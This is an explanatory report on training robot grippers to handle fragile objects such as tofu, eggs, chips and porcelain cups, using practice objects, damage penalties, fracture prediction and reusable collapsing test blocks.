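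**Size** mattered least. The gain on the real robot is small enough to be chance. Morgan and colleagues also found that changing the size of the handled object made no difference or even helped, because a bigger object is often easier to handle. In most of the tests by Pumacay and colleagues, the size changed by no more than about a quarter, so a practice cup can probably be somewhat larger or smaller than the good one, but this doesn't apply to a cup that barely fits in the gripper.

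**Weight.** In simulation, policies handled heavier objects surprisingly well, but apparently not by adapting to them. In Xu's tests with sealed containers, the instruction mentioned a "full carton of milk" and the carton's weight rose from 32 g to 309 g, while the image stayed the same. Success fell for all six models, but it fell nearly as much when the instruction said "empty" and the weight did not change. The added weight lowered success by at most another 8 percentage points. Success fell further for π0-FAST and π0.5 with open mugs and bowls, but the coffee or soup was visible, so the changed image may have caused some of that drop.

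Xu then compared the first ten movement commands after the gripper closed. People lift heavy objects more slowly, but for most of the models, switching from the ordinary container to the full one changed the commands no more than repeating a run with the ordinary one did. Two models lifted faster when they could see the contents.

These policies probably still succeeded because they close the gripper fully whatever the object weighs, as the models tested by Park and colleagues mostly did. Xu suggests that demonstrations usually record whether the task succeeded but not how carefully the robot handled the object, so a single way of moving works for everything in the training data.

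The practice set needs some objects for which the robot's usual squeeze fails, such as thin plastic cups. A robot that practises only on sturdy mugs does not need to adjust its grip, even if the mugs differ in weight, because a hard squeeze works on all of them.

A robot also can't always see how heavy or slippery something is. For *PhyDEX* (2026), researchers printed three cubes that look the same. One has evenly distributed weight, one has a piece of metal near a corner, and one is hollow and handled with slippery tape on the robot's fingers. When the researchers gave policies the true physical properties of the benchmark's objects as numbers, success rose by 12.5% for one model and 24% for another. An owner could weigh the good teapot on a kitchen scale, which would help if the robot's policy could take the weight as an input.

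The evidence is weakest for friction. Pumacay and colleagues changed it in four tasks, but PerAct could do only two of them. In those two, it succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts with the usual friction, 19 of 50 with changed friction, and 22 of 50 with changed weight. Differences of this size could partly be luck. *SIMPACT* (2025) describes a robot planner that estimates friction from images and simulates a push before making it. Changing the friction caused failures only at extreme values outside the estimated range of 0.3 to 0.5, but pushing an object is less demanding than holding it in the air.

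The table suggests that a practice object should match the valued one in appearance first and in physical properties second. The results of Chen and colleagues support the same order. On average, the models kept about 70% of their usual success when objects moved differently, but only 33% when something blocked part of the camera's view. However, none of the real-robot results in the table involves weight or friction, and physical properties would probably have mattered much more if a crushed cup had counted as a failure.

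### Many cheap objects or one close copy

An owner who wants to protect one particular cup could buy a box of assorted second-hand cups, or could find or make a single close copy. The experiments above don't compare these two strategies directly, but they show what each would need.

The pouring results suggest using at least eight assorted practice cups, and preferably around 32, with 15 or more demonstrations of each. The good cup also has to resemble the practice cups in ways that affect the robot's performance. The eight test bottles were everyday items like those in training, so the robot may not do as well with a cup whose gilded handle is half the usual width. It would help to include cups that are lighter and heavier, wider and narrower, and glossier and duller than the good one. Weight is easy to vary because the same mug can be used both empty and full of rice.

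A robot that practises on a close copy needs fewer practice objects, because it doesn't have to learn about cups in general. If the valued cup belongs to a set that is still on sale, the owner can buy another, which is an almost perfect copy. For an heirloom, someone has to make a replica with the right colour, gloss, weight and surface. The colour test on the real robot shows how much can go wrong when a copy differs in one respect, at least with a small policy trained on nothing else. The score of 0.13 on other bottles after practice on a single one is also a reason for caution, though those bottles were not copies of it.

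There is some evidence that variety helps even when the number of demonstrations stays the same. Pumacay and colleagues trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task, either unvaried or with colours, sizes, lighting and the other factors all varied. When everything varied in the test as well, the success rate was 6.4% after unvaried training and about 27.5% after varied training. This favours variety when nobody can predict what the robot will face. The best argument for practising on a copy is that an owner with one cup on one shelf can predict this. Tobin and colleagues' results also give some support for using a copy, since realistic shapes worked better than random ones when there were few training objects.

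A direct comparison would be fairly cheap. Researchers could buy ten identical porcelain cups to serve as the valued objects, then train one policy on 480 demonstrations with 32 assorted cups and another on 480 demonstrations with a single replica. Both policies would then handle the porcelain cups, and the researchers would count broken cups as well as completed attempts.

Until someone does this, assorted cups seem the safer choice for most households. If one of 32 cups has a misleading colour or weight, it affects only a thirty-second of the practice, while a fault in a single replica affects all of it. The exception is learning how much force would break the good cup. Almost any second-hand mug survives a hard squeeze, so one practice cup as weak as the good one could be more useful for this than all 32 assorted cups.

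## Practising on a rigid stand-in before touching tofu

A robot that learns by trial and error may learn to leave a practice cup alone if the cup is as fragile as the good one, because the robot loses points for each breakage and breaks something in most of its early attempts. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with a simulated block. In a later study with tofu, the robot first practised on a rigid object of the same shape, which avoided the problem but may have left it with a firmer grip than it needed.

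### Why a robot avoids what it might break

Huang and colleagues used a simulated five-fingered hand with touch sensors in its fingertips. The hand had to press a block with more than 5 N of force, which earned 5 points. If the impact went above 3 N at any moment, the block counted as broken and the attempt ended with a loss of half a point.

Impact here means a sudden rise in force. If f_t is the force that a fingertip measures at step t, the impact is

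m_t = max(0, f_(t+1) − f_t).

The hand made 20 movements a second. Raising the force from 0 to 5 N in one movement broke the block, but raising it over several movements did not.

With only these points to learn from, the hand never mastered the task. It broke the block a few times by accident and then avoided it. A success earned ten times as many points as a break lost, so touching the block would gain points on average if more than one attempt in eleven succeeded. A hand that starts with random movements probably succeeds less often than that, and once it avoids the block, it gets no further chance to improve.

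There are simpler ways to protect a block. One could limit the torque of the motors, but some tasks need a high force for a moment, such as turning a lever. One could also limit the total force, but then somebody has to know in advance how much the task requires. Huang and colleagues chose a damage penalty instead, which is a deduction from the reward for force, stress or breakage. For an impact of m newtons at one fingertip, they deducted

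m × (1 − a(m)), with a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2))).

The function a(m) measures how acceptable an impact is, from almost 1 for a light touch to almost 0 for a hard knock. The penalty is about 0.12 points for an impact of 1 N, 1 point for 2 N, and nearly 5 points for 5 N. A hand that builds up to 5 N in five steps of 1 N loses about 0.6 points in total.

The penalty encourages the right behaviour, but only in a hand that already touches the block. When the block was unbreakable, the hand learned quickly without the penalty, though it hit the block hard. With the penalty, it avoided contact altogether, because it lost points for touching the block before it had earned any for pressing it. On the breakable block, the penalty did help, but the hand learned much better once the team added a further reward.

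### A reward for curiosity

The further reward was a bonus for surprise. As the hand practises, five neural networks learn to predict the penalty that each movement will bring. The hand earns a bonus when the actual penalty is one that the networks considered unlikely. Let r be the penalty, written as a negative number, and p the probability (strictly, a probability density) that the networks gave it. The penalty and the bonus then add up to

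b × (−log p) + (1 − b) × r,

where b is near 1 for mild penalties and near 0 for severe ones. After a light touch, the bonus largely replaces the penalty, and after a hard knock, the penalty remains. The bonus for a familiar touch shrinks as the predictions improve. There is no bonus without a penalty, so the hand can't earn one by waving its fingers in the air.

Tying the bonus to the penalty seems to matter. When the hand received a bonus for any surprising outcome, whether or not it involved an impact, it tried unusual poses but rarely touched the block. With the bonus tied to the penalty, it learned to press the unbreakable block as quickly as it had without any penalty, and more gently. This was also the only version that learned both tasks well. The bonus can be set to excuse more impact, which makes the task easier to learn but leads to harder impacts on average.

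The team repeated the experiment with a real robot hand and a foam block attached to a force sensor. The software ended the attempt and deducted the points whenever the impact passed 3 N, so the foam did not have to break and the robot could practise on the same block any number of times. Over three training runs, the hand with the curiosity bonus again learned the fragile task most consistently.

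However, it breaks only when force rises suddenly, so the hand could press as hard as possible without breaking it, provided the force increased gradually. An egg cracks once the force is high enough, however slowly the robot squeezes. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that impact is only one part of gentleness, and they suggest penalizing total force in future work.

Penalties don't always make a robot avoid contact. In one simulated task in *OopsieVerse*, a robot learned from scratch to put down a plate and was penalized only for loads above a damage threshold. It completed over 80% of its attempts without damage, compared with almost none when it had only the task reward. Light contact carried no penalty, which may be why the robot didn't learn to avoid it.

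### From a rigid object to simulated tofu

Ikemura, Dong and colleagues, whose stress penalty was described earlier, trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to pick up and push small blocks of tofu. The simulator represents the tofu as particles and calculates the stress on each, which no sensor could measure inside real tofu. The stress is used only to score the robot during training and is not an input to its policy, which works from a point cloud, a set of points on the object's surface recorded by a depth camera.

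For picking up, the reward combines four terms for the task and one for stress:

R = 0.3 r_a + 0.7 r_l + 1.0 r_g + 2.0 r_s − 0.00005 P.

- r_a rewards approaching the tofu. It equals e^(−20d), where d is the distance in metres between the gripper's centre and the tofu, so it is about 0.14 at 10 cm and 1 at no distance.
- r_l rewards lifting, and rises with the tofu's height up to a limit.
- r_g rewards closeness to the target position, by the same formula as r_a.
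- r_s is 1 if the tofu is within 2 cm of the target height and 0 otherwise.
- P is the stress penalty, which grows with the stress inside the tofu. The small factor in front brings it to the scale of the other terms: 20,000 pascals (newtons per square metre) becomes 1 point.

The penalty on its own made the robot so cautious that it did not touch the tofu. The formula suggests why. The robot already collects most of the reward for approaching when it holds its open gripper around the tofu, which causes no stress. If it starts to close the gripper, the stress rises before the tofu has left the table, so the robot first learns that gripping lowers its reward.

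The team tried two ways of getting the robot past this stage. The first was a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard training tasks, in which the robot practised on a rigid object of the same shape before moving on to the soft tofu. A rigid object in a simulator doesn't deform and has no internal stress, so the robot can learn to reach, grip and lift without being penalized for stress. The second was to give the robot 20 human demonstrations, which the demonstrators recorded carefully to keep the stress low.

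A pick-up counted as successful if the cylinder of tofu rose at least 9 cm above the table, even if the tofu was damaged.

| Training | Cylinders picked up |
|---|---|
| Stress penalty alone | 0% |
| Stress penalty, after practice on the rigid object | 90% |
| Stress penalty and 20 demonstrations | 97% |
| Stress penalty, rigid practice and 20 demonstrations | 98% |

Practising on the rigid stand-in helped a robot enormously if it had no demonstrations to learn from, but made almost no difference if it did. Someone willing to record 20 careful demonstrations could probably skip the stand-in for a task like this.

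The penalty was still necessary. In the team's trials, robots given only the rigid practice or only the demonstrations either failed the task or damaged the tofu. The demonstrations showed gentle handling, but the robot then went on to learn by trial and error, and without a penalty nothing in its score favoured staying gentle.

The robot doesn't always need a rigid stand-in to overcome its avoidance of the tofu, either. In the pushing task, it had to move the tofu to a circle with a radius of 2 cm, and it succeeded in 72% of its attempts with the penalty alone. Pushing is probably easier to discover because a slight nudge towards the circle raises the reward at once. In the team's tests with a cube of tofu, pushing also caused far less stress. Peak stress here is the highest stress in the tofu during an attempt, in pascals, averaged over the successful attempts.

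| Training | Cubes picked up | Peak stress in picking up | Cubes pushed to the circle | Peak stress in pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rigid practice or demonstrations | 98% | 20,018 | 76% | 4,848 |
| Penalty and demonstrations | 97% | 12,766 | 68% | 3,720 |
| Penalty, demonstrations and rigid practice | 98% | 15,107 | 84% | 4,612 |

With the penalty and the demonstrations, the robot picked up the cube about as often as it did after ordinary training, with 36% less peak stress.

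### The wet foam test

To gauge how hard the real robot squeezed, the team soaked a block of foam with 21 g of water and weighed it before and after each attempt to pick it up. Harder squeezing forced out more water. Each policy had ten attempts, with no further training on the real robot.

| Training | Foam picked up | Share of water lost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 20 demonstrations only | 4 of 10 | 9.5% |
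| Reinforcement learning without penalty, rigid practice or demonstrations | 10 of 10 | 41.9% |
| Penalty and demonstrations | 10 of 10 | 10.0% |
| Penalty, demonstrations and rigid practice | 9 of 10 | 21.7% |

The robot squeezed nearly 9 g of water out of the foam after ordinary training and about 2 g after training with the penalty and demonstrations, so the gentleness it learned in simulation carried over to a real object. The robot trained only by imitation squeezed out just as little water, but it failed to pick up the foam in six of its ten attempts. Its water loss may be low partly because it hardly gripped the foam in some attempts.

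The foam is itself a substitute for tofu. The team attributes the successful transfer to the similar physical properties of the two materials. Foam is better for measuring a squeeze because it recovers and can be reused, but it has no relevant breaking point. A grip that squeezes out 10% of the foam's water is lighter than one that squeezes out 42%, but this does not establish whether tofu would have survived the lighter grip.

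The team also tested its policies on real tofu, cut to shape and dyed blue so the camera could detect it. The tofu stayed whole with the combined methods but was visibly damaged after ordinary training. These were single examples because the researchers did not want to waste food, so there is no damage rate for real tofu. An owner could adapt the method to compare two versions of a robot's grip, using a wet sponge and a kitchen scale.

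### Whether rigid practice leaves a firmer grip

The robot that had practised on the rigid object squeezed out about twice as much water as the one that had not. In simulation, peak stress in the cube was also higher after rigid practice, by 18% in picking up and 24% in pushing, and the stress averaged over the whole cube was about a third higher in both tasks. Ikemura and colleagues note that the version without rigid practice often did as well or better at keeping stress low. They do not conclude that rigid practice causes a firmer grip, and what follows is an inference from few trials.

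This is plausible. Practice with a rigid object, like practice with sturdy mugs, gives the robot no reason to grip lightly, and a tight grip is less likely to slip. When the tofu replaces the rigid object, the penalty pushes the robot towards a lighter grip, but perhaps not very strongly. The difference in peak stress between the two versions, 2,341 pascals, changes the penalty by roughly 0.12 points, while the four task terms can total as much as 4. A robot that already lifts the tofu reliably gains little by loosening its grip further, and risks dropping the tofu if it loosens too much.

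The difference in water loss between the two policies is unlikely to be due to chance, since it was much larger than the variation across each policy's ten grasps. It is less clear whether a new training run would produce the same difference, because the simulated results come from only three runs per method and the foam test may well have used only one policy from each. The foam and cube results are also not fully independent evidence if the same policies handled both.

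Another possible cause is that the version with rigid practice spent less time training on tofu, if both versions had the same total training time. More time on tofu might have made it gentler. Rigid practice also helped in the pushing task, where success with the cube rose from 68% to 84%, perhaps partly because the contact was firmer.

One could test the inference by penalizing force during the rigid practice as well. A simulated rigid object has no internal stress, but the simulator can still provide the force at the fingertips, as it did for Huang and colleagues' hand. If the robot then started on the tofu with a lighter grip and kept it, the lack of a penalty in the rigid stage would probably explain the earlier, firmer grip. The same test would work in a kitchen with a solid stand-in that contains a force sensor.

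Three of the same researchers later used a rigid stand-in more narrowly. In *Latent Diffeomorphic Co-Design of End-Effectors for Deformable and Fragile Object Manipulation*, Ikemura, Dong and Pokorny (2026) designed gripper fingers for handling jelly and the movements to go with them. Their program tries thousands of starting positions for the gripper on a rigid model of the jelly, because simulating a soft object every time would take too long, and then tests only the most promising ones on a soft model. The rigid model is accurate enough at the first stage because the gripper has not yet touched anything. Software that monitors the stress in the simulated jelly controls the grip itself, and a policy for the real robot learns by imitating the result.

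On the real robot, this method picked up the jelly in all nine attempts and visibly broke it in one. Much of this success probably came from the newly designed fingers, which curve around the jelly and spread the force, so the result is only weak evidence about practice on its own. But using the rigid object only to decide where the fingers go is consistent with the results for both the tofu and the printed toys.

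The avoidance problem also appeared in the jelly study. For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to develop the fingers and the movements together. The robot avoided the jelly when the stress penalty was strong and typically gripped too tightly when it was weaker. In simulation, it picked up a cylinder of jelly in only 4% of its attempts, with more than twice the stress of the main method. The right penalty strength evidently has to be found for each task, and there may be none that works without demonstrations or other initial help.

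### Fragile objects that the robot has never handled

The tofu robot practised on a simulated version of the food it would later handle. An owner's good china may differ from everything a household robot has practised on, and the robot then has to judge how much force the new object can take.

In *ASPECT*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) report that a simulated robot that had practised on two kinds of object lifted 9.6 out of 10 objects of two new kinds and broke 0.4, on average over five runs. The experiment is very simple. The robot has no camera or fingers. It receives 12 numbers, including its direction, the object's position, and whether the object is a circle or a square and light or heavy, and chooses how far to turn, how far to move and how much force to apply.

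During practice, all circles were light and fragile, and all squares were heavy and withstood more force. In the test, the circles were heavy and the squares were light. The "unseen" objects were therefore new combinations of shapes and weights that the robot had already handled.

ASPECT leaves the trained policy as it is and changes what the policy receives:

1. A program describes the scene in words, using a template that it fills in from the sensor data.
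2. A large language model rewrites the description so that the new object becomes the most similar one from practice. A light square, for example, should become a light circle.
3. A neural network rebuilds the robot's input to match the new description, while keeping the object's position.
4. The policy acts on the rebuilt input, and so applies the force it learned for light circles.

| Policy | Lifted, out of 10 | Broken, out of 10 |
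|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Original policy after 10,000 more steps of training on the new objects | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Original policy after full training on the new objects | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| ASPECT, without training on the new objects | 9.6 | 0.4 |

For a household, the original policy's failure is at least as instructive as ASPECT's success. Shape and weight always went together during practice, so the policy could not learn which one should determine the force. Its results are consistent with choosing the force partly by shape, pressing hard on light squares and too weakly on heavy circles. A household robot could make the same mistake with a porcelain cup that has a handle if every mug it practised on was sturdy and had a handle. The practice set should therefore contain strong and weak objects of the same shape.

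ASPECT avoids the mistake only because the description includes the right clue. In the simulation, weight always indicates strength, and the robot is given the weight. In a kitchen, a heavy porcelain vase can be more fragile than a light plastic one, and a camera may not be able to tell them apart. A language model could help if the description includes the word "porcelain", since it can connect that word with things that crack, but "vase" alone doesn't indicate how fragile the object is. Palattuparambil and colleagues warn that a wrong match could lead to unsafe behaviour.

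Results with real breakable objects are much less impressive. *MIM-VLA* (2026) describes a robot that senses contact through its gripper's motor. In its demonstrations, which covered soft and breakable objects, the gripper stopped closing as soon as it could hold the object without slipping. In the test, the gripper closed slowly until the motor signals indicated contact, after which there was a strict limit on how much further it could close. It then held the object for ten seconds and released it. Any drop, crack or lasting dent counted as a failure. The robot succeeded in 50% of its attempts with breakable objects from its training, and in 6 of 20 with a raw egg, which it had never handled. With so few trials, the true rate for eggs could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and even 52% would be far too low for an owner's good china.

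## Breaking toy blocks, ping-pong balls and jellies to learn to pick up food

A robot can prepare to handle fragile food by breaking other things first. In *Learning Food Picking without Food*, Yagawa, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023) had a robot squeeze toy blocks, ping-pong balls and jellies until they gave way, then pick up tofu, bananas, potato chips and tomatoes. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to letting a robot break substitutes to protect the real food. OMRON (2023), whose research company OMRON SINIC X carried out the study with Keio University, reports that the method was effective, but its summary gives no success rates.

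### Learning from food that breaks

The method started with real food. In *Learning by Breaking* (2022), Ishikawa, Hamaya and colleagues used a two-finger gripper with touch sensors to squeeze food until it broke. The sensors recorded each squeeze, including the moment the food broke, and a neural network learned from these readings to predict when a break was coming.

Once a piece of food breaks, each earlier sensor reading can be labelled with the time that was left before the break, and the network trains on these labels. If a tomato splits two seconds after the fingers touch it, the readings at 1.5 seconds are labelled as half a second from breaking. When the robot later picks up a tomato, it stops closing the gripper when the network predicts that a break is imminent. The simulator used by Ikemura and colleagues could calculate the stress inside tofu, but a real robot has to infer the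 risk of breaking from surface contact.

Nobody has to set a force limit in advance. According to OMRON, preset limits help little because foods differ so much, even within one category. A ripe tomato and a hard one, for example, need different limits.

The drawback was that training used a lot of food, because the network needed many examples of breakage and each piece breaks only once. The network also worked for only one category of food, so a robot that had learned on tomatoes had to start again with tofu. Tomatoes are cheap enough to sacrifice, but an owner with six good cups can't spare any, and similar cups may be hard to find.

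### Reusable objects for three kinds of failure

Yagawa and colleagues replaced the food with objects they could break repeatedly, chosen to cover three common kinds of fracture: cracking, rupturing and crushing.

OMRON lists the three objects and the three kinds of fracture but does not say which belongs to which. Toy blocks that separate are the obvious stand-in for something that cracks. The jelly and the ping-pong ball could each represent either of the other two fractures, since a jelly can split open or squash flat, and a ping-pong ball can burst or cave in. The summary doesn't explain how the team restored the objects. Reuse is at least plausible for all three, since blocks fit back together, a dented ping-pong ball often pops out again in hot water, and a melted gelatine jelly can set again.

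The objects are poor copies of the food in most other respects. A ping-pong ball is about as round as a tomato, but it is hollow and dry and weighs less than 3 g. The team chose objects that fail under pressure much as the food does, and accepted large differences in appearance, weight and material.

*RoboNinja*, a project on robots that cut soft food around a hard core, used a similar substitute. In many tests, kinetic sand stood in for the soft part and 3D-printed shapes for the core. The researchers chose the sand because its physical properties stay stable. It can be cut with a knife and pressed back into shape for the next cut. They also tested the robot on real food, including bone-in oxtail.

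A practice object can show that a grip is too hard without breaking. In *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch*, Nakahara and Calandra (2025) used a soft toy that makes a noise when squeezed too hard. A robot hand gripped it 1,500 times in 25 hours, and a microphone detected whether each grip was gentle. The grip was too hard 527 times, and each of those grips could have broken an egg.

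From these attempts, a network learned to predict whether a grip would hold the toy and whether the toy would stay silent. The robot then considered 100,000 possible grips and, among those with a predicted chance of silence above 95%, chose the one most likely to hold. In 100 tests, its rate of secure and silent grips was 17% higher than that of a version without touch.

However, the robot practised and was tested on the same toy. Removing the touch sensors mainly worsened the network's predictions of whether the toy would stay in the hand, so the network seems to have predicted gentleness largely from the hand's posture. The posture that makes this toy squeak depends on the toy's width and stiffness, and the same posture would press harder on a wider object.

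### Ignoring the object and keeping the warning signs

A network that practises on blocks, balls and jellies could make the same mistake. It could learn to recognize a jelly by how it yields and then rely on how long jellies usually last, which would work well on another jelly but not on tofu.

Yagawa and colleagues used domain generalization to avoid this. The term covers a family of training methods that aim to make a network work on kinds of data that were absent from its training. Here, each kind of practice object is a domain. OMRON describes the aim as making the skill "object-invariant" but does not specify the method. One common version, adversarial training, would work like this:

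1. One network condenses the touch readings into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network uses this list to predict when the object will break.
3. A third network uses the same list to guess whether the object is a block, a ball or a jelly.
4. Training improves the second and third networks at their tasks, but adjusts the first so that the second does well and the third does badly.

If L_break is the error in predicting the break and L_object is the error in guessing the object, training adjusts the first network to minimize

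L = L_break − λ × L_object,

where λ sets how strongly it should hide the object's identity. Ideally, the third network ends up guessing at random. The list then contains nothing that gives away the particular object, but it still contains whatever helps to predict a break.

What remains could be a change in how the force rises as the fingers close. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (2026) describes such a change in tofu. The robot needed at least 0.5 N to hold it. As the robot squeezed harder, the measured force stopped rising, and the controller set the limit at 1.3 N. Without this check, the robot was allowed up to 2 N and destroyed the tofu. Using fluid-filled rubber fingertips, Maruyama, Watanabe and Uchida had already found that soft and ductile objects (those that deform before they break) show an initial sign of fracture before they fail completely.

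The sensors have to detect this sign. In *Learning Bimanual Scooping Policies for Food Acquisition* (2022), researchers measured the forces on a tool while a robot scooped up grapes, strawberries and tofu. The readings were too noisy to distinguish sturdy food from fragile food or to identify breakages. The researchers suspect that much of the noise came from the tool scraping against the plate. Two fingers closing on a single tomato should produce a cleaner signal, but a robot pulling a cup out of a full dishwasher rack might also get noisy readings.

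Hiding the object's identity from the network may also have a drawback when there are only three objects. If each represents a different kind of failure, a network that cannot tell blocks from jellies also cannot tell cracking from crushing, and it keeps only the signs of failure that all three share. The benefit might then come from practising on varied failures, and matching those failures to the food might matter less than the choice of objects suggests. Training with several objects for each kind of failure could hide the object's identity and still preserve the kind of failure.

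### The test on food, and what a light grip can do

The 2023 study tested its robot on four foods that the network had not trained on. These probably cover all three kinds of failure, since chips crack, tomatoes rupture, and tofu and bananas get crushed. OMRON credits the combination of reusable objects and domain generalization, but reports neither the number of attempts nor the results of any other method. The test supports choosing practice objects by how they fail, but without a comparison it does not show that this choice was responsible for the result. One could check this by leaving the jellies out of the practice set and seeing whether the robot then damages more tofu but no more chips.

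Comparing the method with a constant light grip would be just as useful, because light foods need very little force. A later study by Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026), in *SAFE*, made this comparison for a different method. They attached two thin vibration-sensing films to one finger of a soft gripper. A program classifies each half-second of vibration and motor readings as normal contact, slip or fracture. To train it, the team broke real eggshells and potato chips in 89 grasps, and let bottles and paper cups slip in others.

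Their controller starts with a light grip and tries a small lift. If the object slips, the gripper lets go, closes again with 20% more motor current, and repeats the lift. If the program detects a fracture during this stage, the robot ends the attempt. The team compared the controller with a fixed light grip and a fixed firm grip, and counted an attempt as successful if the robot lifted and moved the object without visible slip or damage.

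| Object | Attempts per method | Light grip | Firm grip | Adjusting grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggshell, 4 g | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Potato chip, 2 g | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Soap bottle, 178 g | 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Water bottle, 547 g | 4 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| All nine combinations of object and weight | 46 | 71.7% | 60.9% | 91.3% |

The adjusting grip did best overall, but on the two breakable objects it did no better than the light grip. Its advantage came from sturdy bottles that the light grip could not hold. Starting gently and reacting to slip may therefore explain most of the result, and it is unclear whether detecting fractures saved any objects. It is also unclear whether breaking the toy blocks and jellies helped, since a robot with a good sense of slip might have picked up the chips and tofu without that practice.

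*FORTE* (Shang, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a gripper that measures force and slip through air channels in its soft fingers and applies just enough force to hold the object. It succeeded in 98.6% of its attempts with fragile objects such as raspberries and chips.

Wang and colleagues criticize fracture anticipation because it sets only an upper limit on grip force and doesn't show whether the grip is firm enough. This is a fair point, though a gripper that stops just before the object breaks is already holding as firmly as it safely can. The bigger problem is that stopping there leaves no margin. Tofu that needs 0.5 N is safer at 0.7 N than at 1.25 N, especially once the arm starts to move. What the robot learned from jellies might work better as a backup. The robot would tighten its grip only until the object stopped slipping, or stop sooner if it predicted that the object was about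 to break.

*SAFE* also provides some evidence that what a robot learns on one brittle object carries over to another. Without further training, the robot handled 13 of 15 onion-ring snacks, which crack much as chips do. A light grip might have done as well, but the team did not try one on the snacks. A glass beaker coated with soap was a harder test because it was both breakable and slippery. The robot succeeded in all seven attempts when the beaker weighed about 51 g, but in only seven of eleven when it weighed 167 g, which is still less than many full teacups weigh. A failure could be a drop, a crack or a false alarm.

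### Porcelain

Choosing practice objects by how they fail works less well for a porcelain cup. Porcelain is brittle and bends very little before it cracks, so a robot gets less warning than it does with soft food. For brittle objects, Maruyama and colleagues recommend keeping the pressure below the level that causes fracture, which requires knowing that level beforehand.

That level can differ between two cups from the same set. As Stable Micro Systems' *How to Measure Fracturability and Brittleness* explains, materials with larger defects fracture at lower stress. For a brittle material, the standard formula is

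σ = K / (Y × √(πa)),

where σ is the stress at fracture, a is the depth of a surface flaw, K is the material's resistance to cracking and Y depends on the shape of the flaw and the object. A scratch four times as deep therefore halves the stress that the cup withstands there. Even breaking an identical cup in practice gives only a rough limit for the good one, particularly if the good one is old and has a hairline crack.

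Of the four foods, potato chips are the most like crockery in this respect, so their success rate would be the most useful for a household to know. Sound might also give earlier warning than touch. Wang and colleagues cite research in which materials gave off high-frequency vibrations before they visibly failed. But their own system detects a crack only once it exists, which may be early enough to save most of an egg but is too late to prevent damage to a good cup. They leave prediction to future work.

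The bigger difference is that porcelain probably breaks far more often from a knock or a fall than from a squeeze. Suppose the 250 g cup from the earlier example slips from a gripper 90 cm above the floor. It lands at about 4.2 m/s with an energy of 0.25 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 2.2 joules. If it stops within a millimetre, the average force is about 2,200 N, more than 500 times the 4.1 N that each finger needed to hold it. The impact lasts about half a millisecond, but the program in *SAFE* produces a new result only about every ten milliseconds, by which time stopping the fingers from closing can't help.

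To protect the cup, the robot has to grip it firmly, keep it clear of the tap and set it down slowly. Practising on jellies doesn't teach the robot to avoid the tap or set the cup down slowly, and it could interfere with a firm grip. If the network wrongly predicted that the cup was about to break, the gripper would stop closing too soon and the cup could fall. False alarms in *SAFE* carry a similar risk. Its program mistook 5.7% of the normal samples for fractures, and the controller loosens its grip slightly if the program detects a fracture while the object is in the air. Predicting fractures would be more useful for a thin wine glass or a Christmas bauble, which the grip itself could break.

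A practice object that fails like porcelain would have to break apart when knocked or dropped about as hard as it would take to break the good cup. Setting that threshold requires data on how real crockery breaks, and there is little of it. *Fantastic Breaks* (2023), a collection of 3D scans that pairs broken mugs, plates and bowls with whole ones, describes datasets of real damage to household objects as "virtually non-existent". The data would also need to include how far each mug fell or how hard it was hit. Of the toy blocks, ping-pong balls and jellies in the 2023 food-handling study, the blocks may be the best starting point, because either a knock or a squeeze can scatter them.

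## Test blocks that collapse under too much grip and can be reset

People who wear an artificial hand have much the same difficulty handling an egg as a robot does, because most artificial hands don't let them feel directly how hard they are squeezing. To measure how well wearers control their grip, researchers have built reusable blocks that collapse or sound an alarm at a chosen force. No published study seems to have trained or tested a robot's learned policy on these blocks. They would suit robot practice in some ways, because the experimenter sets the force limit, failure is immediately obvious and it leaves no mess.

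### The Virtual Eggs Test

In *Assessing Hand Function in Trans-Radial Amputees Wearing Myoelectric Hands*, Controzzi, Angelini and colleagues (2025) tested people whose arm had been amputated below the elbow. Participants wore a myoelectric hand, which they controlled by tensing muscles in the forearm. They took the Virtual Eggs Test, which uses 11 plastic blocks. Each block has two parts that slide over each other, and magnets keep its two gripping surfaces a fixed distance apart. If someone squeezes harder than the magnets can resist, the parts slide together and the block collapses. The designers call this a reversible magnetic fuse, because it gives way at a set load and can then be reset. Changing the magnets or the distance between them changes how much force the block can withstand.

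Five of the blocks count as fragile and collapse at 0.4 to 4 N. The other six count as robust and collapse at 5 to 11.5 N. This range happens to include most of the foods in Park and colleagues' simulated tests, such as the egg and the cherry tomato. But Controzzi and colleagues chose the limits to make the task suitably hard, and they warn that the values may not represent particular real objects.

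The test goes as follows:

1. The participant spends up to four minutes squeezing all the blocks to find out when each one collapses.
2. The participant takes the strongest block, handles it again and may break it on purpose.
3. The participant presses a button to start a timer, pinches the block, carries it over a barrier 8 cm high and presses the button again. This happens seven times, in alternating directions.
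4. The participant repeats steps 2 and 3 with the next weaker block, and so on down to the weakest.

In a test of people, it makes sense to have them break each block first, so that they know its limit and the test measures whether they can stay below it. A robot can't break the good cup to learn its limit, so its practice should often include blocks whose limits it doesn't know. When the blocks look alike and their limits vary, the best policy is probably to use the lightest grip that reliably holds, which is also a sensible way to pick up an unfamiliar cup.

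### Why weight matters as well as breaking force

Controzzi and colleagues describe each block by its breaking force divided by its weight:

φ = F_break / (mg).

They assume that, for a given friction, this ratio determines how difficult the block is to handle. The grip window shows why. Dividing all of it by the weight gives

1 / (2μ) ≤ F / (mg) < φ.

The lower limit now depends only on friction. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least the block's weight, so a block with φ = 2 tolerates up to twice the necessary force. If φ is below 1, the block breaks before two fingers can lift it. A breaking force of 4 N therefore leaves a wide margin for a 40 g block (φ is about 10) but makes a 500 g block (φ is about 0.8) impossible to lift intact.

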